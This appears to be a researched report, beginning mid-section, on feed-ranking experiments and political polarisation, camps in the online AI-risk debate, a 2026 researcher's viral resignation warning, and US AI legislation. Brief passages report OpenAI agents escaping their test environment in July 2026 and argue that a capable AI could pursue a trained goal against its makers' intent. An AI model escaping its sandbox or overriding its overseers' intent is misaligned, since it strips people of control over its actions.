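With all five taken together, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 of a standard deviation. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other averages about 40 degrees. It narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People appeared to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

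The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about opponents' support for violence. They tested ten main outcomes, so at least one had a fair chance of looking significant by luck. The result on polarisation would not pass the strictest correction for this, but the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which counts in its favour.

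In the table, SD stands for standard deviations, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Some intervals are approximate, calculated from published standard errors or p-values.

| Study | Platform and dates | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, April–August 2020 | Random 1% of users with a chronological feed, and a sample of the rest | Ranked or chronological feed | Main right-wing party gained more than main left-wing party in 6 of 7 countries (each difference significant) |
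| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | 806 | First ten tweets of each feed | Ranked tweets 0.24 SD more hostile to the other side, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about it (both p < 0.001) |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, September–December 2020 | About 23,000 and 21,000 | Chronological feed for three months | No significant change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, July–September 2023 | 4,965 | Ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks | Switching on: 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21). Switching off: 0.02 SD (−0.03 to 0.06). No change in affective polarisation |
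| Piccardi and colleagues | X, July–August 2024 | 1,256 | Fewer or more hostile posts for a week | Fewer: 2.1 degrees warmer (0.15 to 4.06). More: 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79) |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, September 2024–February 2025 | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings | Affective polarisation down 0.027 SD (0.003 to 0.051) |

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed feeds to different degrees. Switching to a chronological feed changes almost everything a person sees, and some of those changes may cancel out. In the Facebook experiment, the switch increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources but reduced uncivil content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to make people hostile, so they had a better chance of finding an effect. They also recruited only people whose feeds contained a certain amount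 of political content.

The results also depend on the platform and the year. Gauthier and colleagues stress that their findings depend on what X's owner wanted from the feed in 2023, and X could have changed the ranking during the study without telling them. Facebook's feeds in 2020 had a different owner and mix of content.

The experiments also differed in how much of a person's social media use the researchers could alter. Researchers without a platform's cooperation usually rely on a browser extension that reorders a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a separate guide by Piccardi and several colleagues, explains the method. Stray and colleagues could not change feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media, and their participants spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in a desktop browser. Piccardi's participants had agreed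 to use X only in a browser, and kept it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Stray's experiment was longer, but its treatment was therefore probably weaker on any given day.

That may help explain why its effect was smaller, but the two results are hard to compare precisely. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1 and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. However, the 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes cooler feelings towards one's own, so warmth towards opponents probably rose by less than 1.5 degrees in the longer study. Both estimates are also so uncertain that the true effects could be the same, or one could be several times the other.

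The length of treatment could affect the results, because an effect might fade as people get used to a new feed or grow as they follow new accounts. Stray and colleagues argue that users generally adjust to a change of ranking within about three months, and that their results therefore show a stable effect. Their experiment ran for six months, but the last main survey took place in January, after three or four months of treatment for most people. Only 3,739 participants answered it.

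None of these experiments could show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Suppose people would see 10 hostile posts a day if no feeds were ranked. If ranking rewards hostility, politicians may write more hostile posts. Someone with a chronological feed might then see 20 a day, and someone with a ranked feed 25. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 5, even though ranking has added 10 hostile posts to the chronological feed and 15 to the ranked one. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about the Facebook experiment, which could not detect any effect of ranking on what people choose to post.

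Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. This is a reasonable prediction, but politicians might instead learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate while attacking their opponents in other ways.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. This fits their argument that turning off ranking has little effect while people still see the same accounts. But leaving Facebook also removes everything else people do there, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ranking.

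### Ranking posts to bridge divides

If ranking by engagement rewards division, platforms could instead use bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people from opposing groups both value. It resembles the rule in the previous section that scored a post by its response rate in whichever group liked it less. X already uses a form of it for Community Notes, which are corrections and context that users add to posts. Polis, an online tool for public consultation, also uses a form of it.

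The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the best field test of the idea so far, and it gives only weak support for bridging in this strict sense. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the definition, had a language model score posts as an average Republican and an average Democrat would, then gave posts priority according to the lower of the two scores. Its estimated effect on polarisation was the smallest of the five rankings, at 0.011 of a standard deviation, and was not statistically significant. The researchers had not systematically checked the model's scores against the opinions of real partisans, so the idea may be better than this version of it.

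Only two rankings significantly reduced polarisation on their own. "Add News" lowered it by 0.044 of a standard deviation, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" lowered it by 0.042. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had a smaller, non-significant effect. The experiment was not precise enough to establish that any one ranking was better than the others, but the results suggest that moving hostile posts down matters, which would fit Piccardi's result.

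Together, the five rankings led people to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this effect, perhaps because they put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds. Such rankings may be easier to introduce in news comments. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that ordering comments by those two qualities made them seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

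The effect on time spent on the platforms is less clear. It fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. These changes were 7% to 11% of the time recorded, because people used the sites so little on their computers. X could apparently have adopted some of these rankings without users spending less time there, though Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 30 seconds a day.

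A platform could also choose posts by what people say they want and penalise hostility. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that chose the tweets each user wanted and broke ties in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This feed contained much less hostility than the ranked feed without giving people more posts from their own side, but the researchers did not test it on users.

Someone still has to decide which posts are constructive, and that can be difficult. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing a feed to change political attitudes raises serious ethical questions, and say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. Among their methods, a rule that requires approval from both parties holds back any true claim that one of them dislikes. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking also did not insert posts that a language model judged too pessimistic,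 which could exclude justified warnings along with exaggerated ones.

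## The online debate about AI risk and its camps

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of ranking on posts about AI risk. Researchers have described what people post about AI on several platforms and which posts get attention, and one warning in September 2026 can be traced fairly clearly from X to Congress. Knowing who is arguing helps in interpreting this evidence, because the labels "for AI" and "against AI" describe the camps poorly.

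### Four camps

Some people fear losing control of AI because they think companies may soon build systems more capable than humans without knowing how to make them do what people want. They generally don't claim that today's models could cause extinction. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but says current models pose no such threat.

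Others put present harms first, such as biased automated decisions about jobs, credit and policing, bad treatment of workers, and environmental damage. They think these harms mostly reflect existing inequalities and that developers are responsible for what they build. Bristow and colleagues warn that the usual label, "near-term", can make people with these concerns sound short-sighted, although discrimination is likely to remain a problem for a long time.

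Accelerationists argue that delay also does harm, for example by holding up medicines, and that a free country that slows down may lose its lead to an authoritarian one. Many use the label "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a counterpoint to effective altruism.

A fourth group doubts that the technology is as powerful as its makers and its most alarmed critics claim. Some of them call language models "spicy autocorrect" and see talk of superintelligence as free advertising for AI companies. The companies do have an incentive to exaggerate. But the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only complete text, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

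These camps overlap. Many people who put present harms first also think companies exaggerate what AI can do. Accelerationists and doubters both dismiss warnings of extinction, but accelerationists expect AI to become very powerful, while doubters don't. According to the Los Angeles Times column on Trump and AI safety, which draws on a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, people's camps depend on how imminent they think the danger is, whether they think anyone can control AI's development, and whether they expect rivals to cooperate. A person's party doesn't determine their answers to these questions.

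### How "AI safety" and "AI ethics" became opponents

The dispute between people worried about loss of control and those worried about present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes a divide between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on AI that might transform the world. Presentists called the futurists' concerns overblown and a distraction, while some futurists thought their concerns dwarfed all others. People came to call the presentists' field "AI ethics" and the futurists' field "AI safety".

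The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who were also trying to reduce harm from AI objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) nevertheless cites broad support for a pause as evidence that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics agree. The objection is compatible with that support, because someone can want a pause and still disagree with the letter's reasons for it.

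Each side also accused the other of bad faith. Critics from AI ethics described the safety community as a wealthy, insular group that worried about extinction because it was the only AI harm likely to affect its members. People in AI safety complained that their critics used insults such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that fixing biased software while ignoring uncontrollable AI was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

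Bristow and colleagues call the opposition between the two groups a false binary. Both distrust the companies, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the danger, and support many of the same policies. Opinions on some questions, such as whether companies should release their models for anyone to download and modify, don't divide neatly between the groups. Other camps include security professionals, the open-source community and supporters of "d/acc", who want to speed up defensive technologies in particular.

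One reply is that the two sides really do disagree about priorities. *Mind the Gap!* describes the "distraction argument" that work on unlikely catastrophes uses up money, talent and attention that people harmed today need. It also describes the "scoping argument" that the recommendations of AI ethics may not be tractable.

Disagreement over priorities can involve values as well as probabilities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut the chance of human extinction from AI by a thousandth of its current value. The second would certainly save 5,000 lives, mostly of poor people, by correcting a biased hospital system. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the first programme saves 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average. If the chance is 0.001%, it saves 80. Two officials who only count lives would therefore choose differently if one accepted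 the higher figure and the other the lower. A third might accept the 10% figure and still choose the hospital programme, because she thinks the state owes most to people it already treats unfairly.

Bristow and colleagues accept most of this. They suggest that the root of the dispute may be disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and they describe a difference in values between helping the greatest number and helping the worst off. But they claim that these differences don't divide people into two opposed teams. That seems right, and it leaves room for cooperation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a proposal by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that people with different theories should agree on urgent practical steps and leave the theories unresolved. This would work better for a rule that serves both groups, such as independent audits, than for dividing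 a fixed research budget.

The distraction argument also includes the factual claim that talk of extinction causes neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this claim, arguing that technology executives probably dominate policy discussions because they were already powerful, and that a wider range of possible dangers strengthens the case for regulating now. These replies weaken the causal claim, but they don't help an official who has to choose between the two programmes.

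### What studies of AI posts have measured

*Memes > Doom* examines about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, which had more than 2 billion views. The researchers searched for keywords that suggested positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos, and used language models to classify them by stance and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about 3 to 1 and were mostly memes, special effects or tips for work. Existential risk accounted for 8% of views of the opposing videos, compared with 22% for complaints that AI steals from artists. If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds for views, existential risk received about 2% of them.

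The ratio depends partly on the choice of keywords, and someone who posts a video of dancing AI pandas may still fear the technology. The researchers also didn't rate how extreme each video was, so they couldn't test whether videos like one warning that AI can be "very demonic" spread more widely than calmer ones on the same subject. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk simply showed well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

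An earlier study of YouTube, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), also found that entertainment and practical uses of AI were associated with more views, likes and comments, and that controversies such as AI art drew many comments. Speculative scenarios about the future tended to attract viewers who already knew the subject. These are correlations, but neither study suggests that predictions of doom generally do better on video platforms.

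Campaigners can also pay for an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that videos on the channel of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, had a total of just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. A researcher who looked only at view counts could easily mistake the effect of that payment for algorithmic amplification.

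*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) uses data on all activity from December 2024 to May 2025 on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. For each of about 170,000 users who had posted or reposted about AI, a language model read up to ten posts and labelled the user as for, against or neutral. It labelled 72% as neutral, 27% as on one side and 2% as on the other. The users nonetheless formed two groups that rarely reposted each other, and the separation between them was wider than the average separation between groups on any of the other topics.

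Most users in both groups were neutral (70% in one and 93% in the other), so the groups may have differed in their interests, such as technical news and art, rather than being hostile camps. The true share of neutral users may be lower, because the model tended to label posts that contained only a headline as neutral. The labels record which side people took on AI in general, rather than on AI risk, and don't measure how far apart their views were.

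Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, comes closer to measuring whose posts about AI get attention. Among 392 posts about AI and work found by keyword search, the optimistic ones received about as much engagement as the worried ones. Among 96 posts from 20 selected accounts, those by optimists, such as technology executives, received 3.1 times as much engagement as those by journalists and critics.

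The second comparison is much weaker than it looks. The critics' posts came from accounts with an average of 725,000 followers, exactly as many as the most popular critic on the list has. If the published figures are right, all 35 posts came from that one journalist. By the same reasoning, at least 49 of the 61 optimistic posts came from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Bose adjusted for audience size by dividing engagement by the logarithm of the number of followers, which reduces a ninefold difference in audience to about 17%. Per follower, the optimistic posts got only about a third as much engagement as the critic's. Bose also found no advantage for optimists on Reddit.

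Other studies measured sentiment, which is a poor measure of how extreme views are. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) tracked discussion around the 2023 pause letter. Standard sentiment tools missed a change in the debate that the researchers could see for themselves, so they coded keywords instead. *Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, used a standard sentiment tool to compare just 300 posts from Twitter with 300 from Reddit.

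None of these studies shows whether extreme posts about AI risk spread further, or whether ranking would be the cause if they did. Twitter's ranking favoured hostile political posts in 2023, so it probably favoured insulting posts about AI too. But it had not especially favoured parties far from the political centre, which gives no reason to think it would favour a calm forecast of catastrophe. X has also changed its scoring since those studies, so they may not describe the feed that carried the warnings of September 2026. X could test whether its ranking favours extreme posts about AI by repeating Twitter's comparison of ranked and chronological feeds for those posts.

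### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

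The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*) and more than 100 million within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. The thread probably reached far fewer than 100 million people, because one person can view a post several times and X had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026 (Axios, 2026, *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*). Lichtenberg, however, treats each view as a separate account.

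Ranking may have helped at this stage, but nobody outside X can tell how much. The published totals don't show how many views came from recommendations rather than from followers' reposts or links in news articles. Lichtenberg mentions the timing of the algorithm as one possible trigger but offers no evidence. Coxon also had help from colleagues. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that the post gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, replied that Coxon was correct.

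Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment in July. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Both explanations could account for the difference between Coxon's audience and Leike's, but so could a change in X's ranking.

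Journalists were involved almost from the start, rather than just picking up a post that was already popular. International Business Times says the Wall Street Journal "first broke the story" with comments from Coxon. CNN and WIRED also interviewed him, and on Sunday he appeared on NBC's "Meet the Press". This coverage reached people who never use X, but it also introduced mistakes. Hubinger had written that the chance of extinction within a decade was ">10%", but Scripps News reported it as under 10%, perhaps by misreading the symbol.

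The warning reached Congress both directly and through the press. By Wednesday the Republican senator Ted Cruz was discussing it on the television programme "The View", where he said he had read the whole thread. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, used X to request a special House session on AI, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. The post's influence in Washington probably depended more on who read it than on how many people did, and the politicians then passed the warning on to their own audiences.

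Some accounts exaggerate the letter's effect in Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and that Thune had said in late July he had been working on it "for quite a while". A bipartisan group in the House had also proposed compulsory security audits in July. The letter seems to have given lawmakers a reason to speak about bills they already wanted. Democrats led the response, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them.

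By October, politicians were helping to keep the warning in the news. Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Although no algorithm prompted Coxon's invitation, Menin might never have heard of him if his thread had reached as few people as Sharma's.

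### Whether these views are extreme

Coxon's September warning was fairly close to public opinion and to what some leading figures in the industry had said, though it sounds extreme because people rarely talk or behave as if AI might kill them within a few years. Most respondents in that month's Politico poll thought AI might really destroy humanity. Cruz recalled that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, had put the odds at 10–20%, and Hinton has given the same range for an AI-driven catastrophe.

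Company heads are a doubtful standard, because they may benefit from making their products sound powerful. AI researchers in general are a better one, and many of those surveyed in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. By that measure, Coxon's claim was well within the range of expert opinion, although his 2030 deadline was unusually early.

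The word "could" also makes the claim easier to accept, because it fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Coxon was more specific in New York, where Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* quotes him as saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", and that this could end in extinction. A probability above 50% is a much bolder claim. However, it refers to losing control, not to extinction, so it is not directly comparable with the figures from Musk and Hinton. Coxon's proposals were milder. He wanted a slowdown, and told NBC that the companies should be allowed to regulate themselves while Congress worked on longer-term rules.

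The same test applies to people who confidently dismiss the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the reasoning of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in steps:

1. Claims that nobody can test are speculation, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof.
2. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary, and nobody can test it.
3. The claim also contradicts itself, because it imagines AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a faulty instruction blindly.
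4. Fear of extinction from AI is therefore unfounded speculation.

The demand for strong evidence is reasonable, especially when someone gives a precise probability. The third step is much weaker. A very capable system could understand that its makers had wanted something else and still pursue the goal its training gave it. The claim that nobody can test such warnings is only partly true. A forecast of extinction can't be confirmed in time to be useful, but Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. People will be able to check that, although the word "could" again makes his prediction harder to prove wrong.

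Whether dismissal is extreme depends on how far it goes. In the 2023 survey, between 49% and 62% of researchers put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction below 10%, so a post that calls extinction unlikely expresses a common view among researchers. A post that calls the idea unfounded, or a hoax, goes further, because a researcher who puts the chance at 5% still thinks there is a danger worth assessing. Among the public, only a minority on both left and right believe there is little or no risk, though the Politico poll suggests that this view is not rare.

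Wide reach for either view is therefore a distortion only if it gives readers a false idea of how many people agree. Coxon claimed that senior people at AI companies express more fear in private than in public. His thread may have corrected a false impression if that is true, or created one if it is not. The colleagues who backed him on X chose to speak up, so their support is weak evidence of what the rest believe. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would be much better evidence.

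## What polarised debate does to the governance of risk

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the most serious risks of advanced AI, although senior members of both parties said they wanted one and most voters agreed. Polarisation may be one reason, but industry lobbying, technical uncertainty, rivalry with China and disputes within each party could also explain this. In some of the year's failed attempts, Republicans blocked other Republicans.

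### How division affects what can pass

Most American laws need more than a simple majority. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes sixty of the hundred senators, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Jones (2001) points out in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* that people tend to overlook these thresholds when they blame stalemate on divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other controls Congress.

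Suppose senators rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban). Current law is at 2, the median senator's ideal is 6, and each senator votes for whichever option is closer to his ideal. If the senator who would supply the sixtieth vote has an ideal of 5, he prefers anything between 2 and 8 to current law, so a bill at 6 can pass. If his ideal is 2.5, he will reject anything above 3. If it is 2, he will block every stricter rule. The median senator's ideal is the same in all three cases, so polarisation that moves the sixtieth senator away from the median can weaken a new law well before it blocks one entirely.

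When Congress can't act, a president may issue an executive order, which the next president can cancel on their first day in office. State legislatures may write their own rules, and companies may make promises they can break without penalty. Polarisation can also undermine the advice lawmakers depend on, if each party comes to see experts who disagree with it as members of the other side.

Party competition can also produce a law quickly. In 1970 President Nixon, a Republican, and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who hoped to replace him, each tried to look tougher than the other on air pollution. Muskie's bill ended up requiring car makers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, and the Senate passed it by 73 votes to none. Both men wanted credit for cleaner air, so in the terms used here the issue was politicised but not polarised. Competition is most likely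 to help in such cases. *Legislating in polarized times* (2018) argues that even polarised parties can agree if both think that refusing would hurt them too much. But a party may block a popular bill to deny its opponents an achievement to campaign on.

### Evidence from Congress

The best-known measure of stalemate comes from the political scientist Sarah Binder. She listed issues from unsigned New York Times editorials between 1947 and 2012 and counted how many ended in deadlock. She classed an issue as salient if the paper wrote at least four editorials on it during one two-year Congress. Brookings' *Polarized We Govern* reports that deadlock rose steadily over half a century and reached 75% of salient issues. A larger agenda probably doesn't explain the recent rise. According to Brookings' *3 charts that capture the rise in congressional gridlock*, the overall agenda expanded in the 1960s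 and grew only slightly after that.

The measure has weaknesses, since a newspaper's editors choose the issues and a conservative may be glad that Congress ignored some of the editors' advice. Its link with polarisation is also loose. The Congresses of 1999–2000 and 2011–12 tied as the most deadlocked since the war, although the parties were closer together in 1999–2000.

Nolan McCarty, another political scientist, counted major laws instead of failures. The ten least polarised post-war Congresses passed almost sixteen each on average, compared with slightly more than ten for the ten most polarised. The difference would have been larger without the laws that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks, which suggests that a sudden disaster can temporarily overcome party division.

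These comparisons cover only a few dozen Congresses, and much else changed as the parties moved apart. In an earlier study, Binder found that polarisation within Congress and disagreement between the two chambers both reduced the number of laws, while divided government had only a mild effect. Jones reached a similar conclusion, and found that polarisation matters less as one party nears the size it needs to defeat filibusters and vetoes. Scholars still disagree about the causes and effects of deadlock, as Roll Call's *Is Negotiating Political Agreement a Lost Art* notes, so none of these estimates is settled.

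Polarisation may reduce the quality of the information lawmakers get, as well as the number of laws they pass. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined almost 22,000 congressional committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that committees quickly became worse at obtaining good information on some issues but changed much less on others. AI became a major subject for Congress after 2010, so the study does not show whether it is among the worst-affected issues.

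### Reversals and the pandemic

Some American policies change almost automatically with the president's party. Since 1993, every president who took over from the other party has reversed the rule on whether foreign groups that provide or promote abortion may receive American aid, for a total of six reversals so far. Laws last longer than presidential orders, but shifts in party power affect them too. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to end or shrink when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when the programme was created.

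The Covid-19 pandemic provides unusually good evidence that party differences over a risk can cost lives. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much people reduced their movements between March and May 2020. People in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 physically distanced 14% less than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over those months and persisted where stay-at-home orders were in force.

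Jacob Wallace and colleagues linked the records of 538,159 people who died in Florida and Ohio to their party registration, and calculated how far deaths in each party exceeded the number expected from earlier years, adjusting for age. Before vaccines were available to all adults, the two parties' excess death rates did not clearly differ. From May to December 2021, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than the Democratic rate, or 43% higher in relative terms.

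That timing suggests that vaccination was responsible for the gap, which was also larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. But the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, and most of the gap came from Ohio. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in their health or their jobs in ways that mattered more in 2021 than before.

Trust in scientists fell during the same period, mostly among Republicans. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 91% to 88%.

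In a pandemic, people who distrust experts can refuse a vaccine, but they have no direct say in how a company trains an AI model. Their distrust would therefore affect AI risk mainly through the officials they elect. It could matter more directly in an emergency that required public cooperation, for example if the authorities asked millions of people to disconnect their computers.

### Where AI rules stood in December 2026

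| Measure | Who backed it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Democratic-run states | Enacted |
| Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | President Trump | In force, but cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| Utah's HB 286 | A Republican state legislator | Failed in 2026, with a new attempt planned for 2027 |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks stalled in September |
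| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | In committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
| White House accord | Trump and six company heads | Signed, and voluntary |

### The fight over state laws

Many states had begun to regulate AI before Congress did. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry association's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Technology companies complained of a confusing patchwork and asked for federal law to preempt state rules. Congress's first attempt, the ten-year ban that the Senate removed in July 2025, would have made states that regulated AI ineligible for $500 million in federal funding.

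The 99 to 1 vote against that ban was bipartisan. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, notes that a Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed it, and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the ban. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, connect the vote to public opinion. In their April 2025 poll, majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, with 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favour. They call the parties "of one mind", which is too strong for a 12-point gap.

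The margin also overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain, and two months later he said the idea was "not at all dead". House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

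Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state rules. Privacy campaigners say the commission has no such power. By late November 2026 the courts had not settled the matter.

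Pressure from Washington may have led Colorado to weaken its 2024 AI law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The new version relies largely on notices to the public and drops many of the old testing requirements. But Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed both versions, had expressed doubts about the first one from the start, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

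California, New York and Illinois kept their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Democrats control all three states, although Republican-led states such as Texas and Utah have passed other kinds of AI rules.

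Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed in February 2026, would have added a Republican state to the group. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the state Senate, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it.

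After defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. One primary in Utah can't show how Republicans elsewhere would vote, and voters may have decided on other issues. But the result suggests that supporting AI safety rules does not yet disqualify a Republican the way supporting limits on carbon emissions came to.

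### Two bipartisan bills in Congress

The Senate bill came closer than any other proposal to agreement among party leaders. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes the version under discussion in September. Companies would have a "duty of care" to design their most advanced products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government might be able to block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

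The bill lost momentum within weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar had told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election. In November, Cruz told the Associated Press that he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

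Obernolte and Trahan divided their 269-page draft of June 2026 into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, such as through a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. It required independent audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

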